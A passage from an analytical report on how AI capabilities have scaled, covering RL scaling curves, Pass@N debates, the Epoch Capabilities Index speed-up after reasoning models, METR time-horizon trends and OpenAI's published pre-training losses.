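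Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the line and the S-curve. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for 200 steps and fitted both to its benchmark scores. The two fits were often almost identical. They then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. When the training set was 48,000 mathematics problems, the scores stayed closer to the straight line. With 5,000 programming problems added, they began to level off, and the line increasingly overestimated them. Both fits predicted later scores well for mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning.

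An S-curve can fit well and still give a poor estimate of the ceiling. For the mathematics run's scores on MATH500, a set of competition problems, the best-fitting ceiling was 100%, the highest value that Cheng and colleagues allowed. For the mixed run on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the same scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps.

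A base model can learn to score above the ceiling fitted for RL. The fitted ceiling for mathematics RL was 36% on the AIME 2024 exam, but the same base model scored 63% after Cheng and colleagues trained it to imitate correct solutions by a larger Qwen model.

Cheng and colleagues credit the straight-line law partly to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the announcement of a commercial reasoning model. It reports log-linear growth in the share of training problems that the model solved in one attempt, and in the share that it solved at least once in 16 attempts. For problems outside the training set, it reports only that accuracy improved smoothly. Meta also measured compute in training steps, though a step takes more compute when the model writes longer attempts. The post is good evidence that RL on a large model can bring steady gains, but weaker evidence that those gains follow a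 particular law.

Accuracy can rise smoothly while a model's behaviour changes abruptly. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long thinking during RL. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then switched to much shorter solutions, and later improved further by lengthening them again.

### A different base model gives a different curve

Khatri and colleagues' formula describes the curve for one model training on one set of problems. Developers change both between releases, so successive releases fall on different curves. As in Jones's Hex experiments, each run's curve could be S-shaped while the best result at each level of compute rises smoothly.

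Shen and colleagues studied how the curve depends on pre-training, using chess because the experiments take little compute and every move can be checked exactly. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and ran RL on chess puzzles, starting from 36 combinations of model size and pre-training length.

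The models with lower pre-training loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. The rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.99 and was strongest at the highest RL compute. Models that had seen more pre-training data also gained more points from each tenfold increase in RL. Shen and colleagues found both effects in a language model with 1 billion parameters, which they trained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

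In these experiments, the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pre-training and RL depended on the size of the budget. Most of a small budget should go to pre-training, because RL achieves little from a weak start. The best share for RL rises with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. These models are tiny, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial models. But the result makes it hard to divide progress between the two stages, since a gain that appears during RL may depend on an earlier pre-training run.

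Extra size seems to help less as models grow. Wolfe describes experiments by Tan and colleagues on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned more from a given amount of RL, but by a shrinking margin. With a small compute budget, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter one because it could train for more steps. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size for RL follows a power law in training compute, as it does in pre-training.

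### New abilities or better odds

RL might teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only make it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers test this with Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RL mostly makes a model more likely to reach solutions it could already find. RL-trained models beat their base models when both had only a few attempts at a problem, but the base models often caught up when both had many. RL often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve, and the reasoning that the RL-trained models used already appeared in the base models' samples. Six popular RL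 algorithms gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

RL can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 0.5% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 15% to 45%, while Pass@1024, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

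Cheng and colleagues found this pattern on some benchmarks and the opposite on others. These are their results for Qwen3-14B before and after RL on mathematics alone:

| Benchmark | One attempt | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100% → 97.5% |
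| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

The same training was also run on Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. Pass@1024 fell in five of the six combinations of the two models and three mathematics benchmarks.

The AIME figures are fragile, because each exam has only 30 questions. Qwen lost two questions on the 2024 exam and gained two on the 2025 exam, and three of those four changes depended on one to three correct answers out of 1,024. Some of the base models' apparent range is also probably due to lucky guesses. Qu (2026) warns in *Primitives and Paths* that many attempts can produce right answers by accident when there are few possible answers. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. On GPQA, which is multiple choice, they would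 almost always include it.

BoxNet answers are harder to guess, because each is a full plan for moving coloured boxes to their targets. Both models solved more of its 100 problems after RL on mathematics. Gemma's coverage rose from 16 to 30 problems, although its average score on one attempt fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. On one problem, Gemma went from no correct plans in 1,024 attempts to 749. Zero in 1,024 is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.29%, so this doesn't prove that the ability was missing before RL. For a user, though, the model would go from almost never solving the problem to solving it nearly three quarters of the time.

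Better odds of a correct answer can also matter a lot in practice. A base model that finds the right answer once in 1,024 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Even if Yue and colleagues are right about where the abilities come from, RL can still produce jumps in what a model does reliably.

Cheng and colleagues also compared how Qwen solved 240 problems before and after RL, sampling 16 attempts per problem from each version. They used another language model to group the attempts by solution method. The average number of methods per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the attempts after RL used a method that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at that problem. In one programming problem, for example, all 16 base attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 attempts after RL used a faster binary search. Some of these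 methods may have been rare in the base model rather than absent, since a method used 10% of the time has a nearly one-in-five chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

Shen and colleagues could study RL's effects in more detail in chess, because they could calculate the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often promoted correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This mix of effects explains how the success rate on one attempt can rise while Pass@16 stays nearly flat, as happened with their larger models.

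### Starting from zero

Qu argues that the two sides of this dispute studied models that started from different conditions. RL's results depend on how often the model already produces a complete solution, and knowing the individual steps is not enough.

Qu tested this with small models and two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each problem called for a sequence of two to four operations. Qu prepared several versions of each model with different amounts of practice, then gave them all the same 150 RL updates. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B versions that could already perform both operations perfectly:

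| Practice examples that combined the operations | Solved in one attempt before RL | Solved in one attempt after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% |

The same RL training produced no gain from the first starting point, a gain of 39 percentage points from the second, and 24 from the third. This resembles the flat start, steep middle and plateau of the S-curve, although here the starting point varied while RL compute stayed the same.

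Small differences in a near-zero success rate can decide whether RL works. Before RL, a version of Gemma with no combined practice also solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. After RL, it solved 47.6% of them in one attempt. Qu later found that this model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before RL, so RL had some correct solutions to reinforce.

These experiments used toy tasks and very small models, but they suggest how pre-training and RL could together produce a jump. A slightly better base model may start to solve a class of problems once in a thousand attempts. RL then has successes to reward and can raise the rate quickly. A developer could also get those first successes by generating more attempts per problem, or by giving the model a few worked examples, as Qu did. In each case, benchmark scores would barely change before RL and rise sharply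 after it.

### Broad gains or one subject at a time

Developers usually run RL on selected subjects, so the overall gain depends on how far the improvement spreads to other subjects. Cheng and colleagues measured this with 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. After RL on mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six. Gemma, trained on the same problems, improved on four and got worse on ten. The table shows some of these results, with one mathematics benchmark for comparison. The scores differ slightly from those in the Pass@N table because Cheng and colleagues used different sampling settings.

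| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5% → 87.4% | 80.9% → 82.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| ToolUse (calling other software) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

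Some of these changes are in the form of the answer rather than the underlying skill. In one ToolUse example, Qwen made the right call and then spoiled the answer by inventing further steps and repeating the call. Qwen's largest gain, from 11.8 to 53.6 on the reading test CoQA, probably came from an improvement in the form of its answers. GPT-3 scored 85 on that test in 2020, so the base model's low score is unlikely to reflect poor reading.

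Adding other subjects to the training improves some scores but not all. With the 5,000 programming problems included, Qwen's scores rose from 23.6% to 30.2% on CodeContests and from 33.1% to 46.2% on AIME 2024, but its IFEval score fell by another three points. When Khatri and colleagues trained on mathematics and programming together, performance in each subject followed its own S-curve. The programming curve reached its midpoint after 1,675 GPU-hours and the mathematics curve after 2,896. The mathematics ceiling was within the margin of error of the ceiling for training on mathematics alone.

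If RL progress follows a separate curve in each subject, it could look gradual overall even if individual subjects jump. Suppose an index averages ten subjects, and RL adds 40 points in each over a short period. The index rises by 40 points in one step if developers train on all ten subjects at once, but in ten steps of 4 points if they add one subject at a time. Someone who works in one of those subjects would notice a jump either way.

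Which of these happens depends partly on how quickly developers can build training tasks. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, found that more varied training data helped agents more than a larger model did. A developer with thousands of varied tasks could therefore produce a broad jump through RL. Gains also spread from mathematics to planning, which suggests that subjects are not fully separate. Cheng and colleagues' main results come after only 200 training steps, compared with 7,400 in Khatri and colleagues' longest run. Longer training on more subjects might spread gains more widely or cause more forgetting.

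If RL teaches mainly narrow skills, as Ord guesses, the speed-up since late 2024 should be strongest in mathematics and programming, and weak or absent in fields where answers are hard to check automatically.

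## The frontier trend since 2023: when progress sped up

The leading models' record scores also show that progress sped up. The best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since September 2024, when OpenAI previewed o1, compared with about 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models before them. The speedup began with a jump worth roughly 9 to 18 months of earlier progress, followed by small, frequent steps.

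### How Epoch AI looked for a speed-up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures:

- the ECI, with an added score for GPT-3.5 that extends it back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, on which steady doubling becomes a straight line
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath
- an index of results on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

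Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first data point, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | can jump and change when reasoning models arrive |
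| Line with an optional break | one or two straight segments | can change once, at any date |
| Logarithmic speed-up | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at date t₀ |

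A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with the scores of later models. It then added the next data point, refitted the curves and repeated the comparison. The main result is the typical error over the following six months, a period that Epoch AI chose in advance.

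More frequent releases can make progress look faster. To check for this, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, one of which draws a line between successive records and reads off a value for every day. All four led to the same main conclusions. Epoch AI also tested how stable each winning curve was by leaving out one data point, or one block of days, at a time. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best.

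Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Across those three, the reasoning split predicted best, with a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Several curves that bend upwards also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The choice of curve affects forecasts, because the reasoning split implies a steady pace from now on, while a hyperbolic curve implies progress that keeps getting faster.

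The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. Nobody fitting curves in June 2024 could have known that a new kind of model would arrive in September, and Epoch AI had already found signs of a speed-up when it drew up the list. Its tests are better evidence that the pace changed than that the change was predictable.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that recent RL has not focused on. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a speed-up.

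### The jump in late 2024

Epoch AI has since updated the ECI trend with data from 1 September 2026. The line through the ten non-reasoning models that set a record for their kind, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6.4 points a year, while the line through the thirteen reasoning models that did so, from o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, rises by 14.2. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. Closing that 4.7-point gap would have taken about nine months at the non-reasoning rate.

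Comparing individual models gives a larger jump. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3, and o1 scored 142.7 eight weeks later. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken about 17 months, so o1 came about 15 months early. However, the 90% intervals are wide (129.9 to 138.7 for Claude and 140.9 to 143.7 for o1). Within these intervals, the gain could be as small as 2 points, or about 4 months of progress, or as large as 14 points, or about 28 months.

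That comparison also leaves out o1-mini, which scored 136.6 in September. Across all models, the record rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December. At the old rate, that 12.7-point gain would have taken about two years. It took six months, which makes it a jump of about 18 months. The trend lines give a smaller figure because o1 scored above its line and the June model, an earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored below its own. Even nine months is more than twice the lead of GPT-4.5, which was about four months ahead of trend after roughly ten times as much pre-training as GPT-4.

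### Small steps since GPT-5

Since then, records have come often and by small margins. These are Epoch AI's scores for the models that set them, starting with GPT-5, whose score is fixed at 150 to define the scale:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Gain over last record | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | 2.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.3 | 61 |
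| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.1 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.5 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.2 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.8 | 47 |

Each model's interval overlaps with that of the model before it, so no single step is certain to be a real improvement. The overall improvement is clear, because even the low end of Claude Fable 5's interval is 9 points above GPT-5. The total gain was 12.5 points in ten months, or about 15 points a year, the same rate as between o1-mini and GPT-5. All thirteen records are within 2.2 points of the trend line, a distance equal to less than two months of progress at the new rate.

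By contrast, the record score barely rose in the year after GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus set the next record, 126.5, almost a year later. The intervals around these scores are wide (120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and 122.1 to 128.9 for Claude 3 Opus), so the true change could have been several points in either direction. GPT-4 was about six months ahead of the non-reasoning trend, and Claude 3 Opus was about five months behind it.

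This supports part of the claim about pre-training, because progress was less even in calendar time when it depended mainly on a few large runs. But the scores were not much further from the trend line, about 3 points then compared with 2 now. Each point represented more months because the old trend was slower. GPT-4 also had fewer competitors. Several companies now release strong models within weeks of each other, so the record rises in smaller, more frequent steps.

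GPT-4 does not look like much of a jump on this scale. In an earlier version of the index that includes older models, Epoch AI put GPT-3.5 at 118.6 in March 2022 and GPT-4 at 125.8 a year later. That gain of 7 points is slightly less than a year's progress at the rate Epoch AI estimated for the period. This is weak evidence, because the uncertainty interval for GPT-3.5 alone runs from 104 to 122.

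### The latest scores

No model in the September 2026 data scored higher than Claude Fable 5. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6. By 1 September the trend line had reached 165.2, and the record was a little over two months behind it. A pause of that length is not unusual, since o1 held the record for 15 weeks. These data predate GPT-6 Astra.

Extending the line to 3 December 2026 gives a score of 168.8, with a 90% prediction interval of 165.2 to 175.0. This forecast is hard to check because on 4 November Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. Globaia, a website that displays Epoch AI's scores, lists the best model at 174 but GPT-4 at only 122, about 4 points lower than in the September data. The scores therefore come from a different fit, so the 174 does not show that progress has sped up again.

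Other evidence suggests a further speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for this speed-up. The ECI record for all companies, however, shows no second break in the trend through June 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warns against reading much into a single strong result, which might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that a developer can't sustain.

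### Dating the break

Epoch AI's earlier analysis put the speed-up in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. It took the 17 models that held the overall record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two straight segments to their scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024. Scores rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

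The 90% intervals were 6 to 11 points for the earlier rate and 13 to 18 for the later one, and the speed-up was between 1.3 and 3.1 times. When Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, two segments fit better than a single line in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra parameters.

The date is much less certain than the speed-up, since its interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The estimated date also depends on the analysis requiring the two segments to meet at the break. Such a model can't show a sudden jump, so the fit spreads the jump over time by starting the steeper segment earlier.

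The later trend lines show how large this effect can be. In September 2024 they were 4.7 points apart, and one was rising 7.8 points a year faster than the other. Extended backwards, they meet about seven months earlier, in February 2024. Forcing the lines to meet can therefore date the change well before the first reasoning model, even if the change began with that model. The April 2026 study avoided this problem by allowing a gap between the lines.

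But the earlier date may not be entirely an artefact, because part of the speed-up seems to have started before reasoning models arrived. Non-reasoning models improved quickly in 2024, by about 12 points a year, from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February to 134.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October. Some of this was probably recovery from the slow year after GPT-4, since Claude 3 Opus was well below the trend.

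### Why the cause is uncertain

Within a few months, developers used more RL, models began to write out their reasoning, and inference compute grew as a result. Epoch AI therefore treats "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" as an imperfect division and says only that the speed-up coincides with these changes.

DeepSeek's models help to separate the effect of pre-training from other causes of progress. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 (interval 128.6 to 135.6) in December 2024, and R1, built on the same base model, scored 139.7 (137.3 to 140.8) less than a month later. The intervals do not overlap. RL and longer reasoning together therefore produced about a year's progress at the old rate, with no new pre-training run. This comparison can't show how much each contributed, because R1 uses both.

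OpenAI's Pro models, which use more compute on each question than the standard versions, give some idea of how much inference adds once a model can reason. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 1.8 points more than GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Pro 2.1 points more than GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 Pro 3.0 points more than GPT-5.5. Each pair came out on the same day, so the extra points cannot come from months of additional research. These differences are about as large as a typical step between records, and four of the eight models in the table above are Pro versions.

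It is harder to explain why progress stayed fast after the initial jump. Developers kept increasing the amount of RL, but they also trained better base models and improved their algorithms. If base models had kept adding 6 points a year, RL and inference would account for the other 8. Nobody can check this split from the index, because the leading companies now apply reasoning training to nearly all their best models. The evidence that RL and longer reasoning caused the jump is therefore much stronger than the evidence that RL alone caused the faster trend.

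### The time-horizon trend

Time horizons have also grown faster. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR compared the doubling times on the two suites:

| Models included | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
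| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 196-day figure on the new suite uses old results for models from before 2023. The 131-day estimate has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days.

On both suites, time horizons have grown faster in recent years than over the whole period. But the measured rate depends on the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes growth over the same period look steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

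On the old suite, time horizons have doubled every 109 days since 2024, which is tenfold growth per year. The earlier doubling time of seven months implied a little over threefold growth per year. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

The time-horizon trend since 2023 agrees well with the ECI. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. At the ECI's growth rate of 14.2 points a year, the time horizon should double about every 129 days, and METR's estimate for models since 2023 is 131 days. But the two measures are not independent. Both rely heavily on programming, so any bias towards the skills that developers train for would affect both.

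The jump from reasoning models looks smaller in METR's data than on the ECI. On METR's old suite, GPT-4o had a time horizon of about 9 minutes and o1 about 39 minutes. With a seven-month doubling time, that gain would have taken almost 15 months. Because o1 came out seven months after GPT-4o, it was about seven months ahead of the trend. On the ECI, o1 scored 13.9 points higher than GPT-4o, which put it about 19 months ahead. Most of the difference comes from the earlier trends. By the 5-point rule, doubling every seven months is equivalent to 8.6 ECI points a year, while the ECI trend for non-reasoning models was 6.4 points a year.

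Later steps were moderate, as these estimates from METR show:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |

The time horizon doubled in the seven weeks between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which put o3 less than three months ahead of the 131-day trend. The next two steps were slightly slower than that trend. As with the ECI, each interval overlaps the next.

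These estimates became less reliable as models improved. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. If a model can do nearly every task in a test, its results would look much the same whether its time horizon was 20 hours or 60.

### Progress on work that is hard to check

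Epoch AI notes that all three measures that show a speed-up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers have worked hardest and computers can check answers. The speed-up may be smaller in other areas. Developers can also tune models to particular benchmarks, which would raise their index scores by more than their general ability.

METR's original tasks are also well suited to RL, since each is self-contained and has clear criteria for success. Yet among those that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

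The November update added tasks that need more judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and said understanding them fully would take much more work.

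These results show that models are weaker at such work, but not that they are improving at it more slowly. Models could be years behind in one field and still improve at the same rate as in programming. When METR looked at other domains, it found very different time horizons but similar exponential growth. Researchers would need to run the same open-ended tests on several generations of models to tell whether progress in judgment has sped up too.

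*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. It compares the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time with METR-style estimates extrapolated from the ECI. The extrapolated lengths are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicts.

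Some of that gap is expected, because benchmark tasks include all the necessary information in writing, while real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a company's code. Naam also compares real work with an extrapolation rather than with METR's own measurements, and the growth figures cover only four months. If slower growth continued for a year or more, it would suggest that the faster trend since 2024 applies mainly to tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers.

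## The pre-training loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Benchmarks test finished models, so they can't show how much of an improvement came from the base model and how much from RL. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pre-training losses of their models, which measure the base model alone. OpenAI's losses show that its base models improved very little between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, although its finished models improved a great deal. In early 2026 its pre-training began to improve much faster.

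### Thirteen models on one codebase

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on the same held-out code. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from pre-training, so anyone who wants to understand progress should track the loss. Publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

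GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, GPT-4o's 0.904 and GPT-4.5's 0.876. These losses mean that GPT-4o typically gave the correct next token a probability of 40.5%, and GPT-4.5 gave it 41.6%. This small difference compounds over every token, so GPT-4.5 gave the correct text of a 1,000-token file a probability about a trillion times higher than GPT-4o did.

The value for GPT-4.5 also tests the original scaling law, which predicted that ten times GPT-4's compute would lower the loss to about 0.81. The loss actually fell only about a third as much as predicted. Part of the shortfall is probably because code is partly unpredictable, which sets a floor below which no model can lower the loss. If the law applied only to the loss above that floor, the two values would put the floor near 0.6. This figure is very rough because it depends on a rounded loss for GPT-4 and an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute.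 *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki also lists the unknown floor as a problem with using loss as a limit.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's base models changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and concludes that almost all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose loss OpenAI did not clearly improve on for more than a year. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a similar loss. Losses began to fall with GPT-5.3 in February 2026 and were far lower by GPT-6.2. An unreleased internal model has an even lower loss.

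Pachocki also claims that new mathematical ability appeared near a particular loss. This resembles the thresholds that Du and colleagues found for exam questions in much smaller models, and it is similarly weak as a basis for forecasting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The loss may limit what RL can achieve with a base model, but it doesn't determine what the finished model can do. GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, yet it was far worse at mathematics than the small reasoning model o3-mini.

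### Seven times faster

In their analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

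The steeper line covers less than a year and only a few models. The fit also can't show a one-off change because it uses two joined lines, as does Epoch AI's dating of the speed-up in the ECI.

Release dates may exaggerate the speed-up. Suppose a developer finishes pre-training two base models 12 months apart, then releases the first after eight months of further work and the second after three. The releases are only seven months apart, so the loss seems to fall 1.7 times as fast as it really did. Shorter delays before release could explain some of the steepening, but far less than a factor of seven.

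OpenAI's progress in 2023 and 2024 may have been faster than it looks on the chart. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, when OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The new one has a larger vocabulary, so it covers the same text with fewer tokens, and each token is harder to predict. If it needs 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference is larger than the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The switch can't explain the fall in 2026, though, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

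Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that the held-out dataset is small. One worry is that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code may have fallen further than their loss on other text. Tests on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this worry less serious. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured their losses on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, and found that the three correlated strongly. OpenAI's training data may differ more from one model to the next, but an improvement this large is unlikely to be confined to code.

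### What could have caused the break

The most obvious explanation is larger runs, because OpenAI went back to scaling up pre-training with GPT-6. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.034 as compute grew about tenfold. At that rate, an increase from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁷, a plausible size for the GPT-6 run, would lower the loss by about 0.06, half of the actual fall. The true share of compute could be lower, because GPT-4.5 also benefited from almost two years of better methods. It could also be higher, because under the original scaling law the same increase would lower the loss by about 0.16, more than the whole fall.

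AI-assisted research could also have sped up pre-training, since models now do much of the coding and experimentation, but the timing fits poorly. A large run takes several months, and fine-tuning and testing follow it, so OpenAI must have chosen the design of its February 2026 model in 2025. AI tools would have needed to make a large difference by then. Their influence should also grow gradually as they improve, but the fitted curve bends sharply. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki expects that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. AI assistance therefore better explains why a fast pace would last than why it began when it did.

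*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a less dramatic account, in which two years of delayed work arrived at once. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. It then fixed its pre-training problems, applied the accumulated research, and scaled up quickly on hardware it already had. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw estimates five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for another large run of three to four months.

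gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but considers it the null hypothesis, the ordinary explanation that others have to beat, and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out. The criticism is fair. Delayed work explains both the slow years and the fast months, while the other explanations cover only the fast months. The delay itself isn't in much doubt, since OpenAI's base models hardly improved for almost three years.

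If gw is right, the best estimate of OpenAI's underlying pace is the average over the whole period. The two fitted lines together show the loss falling by roughly 0.19 in four years, or a little under 0.05 a year, which is twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one. On gw's account, the loss should start to fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

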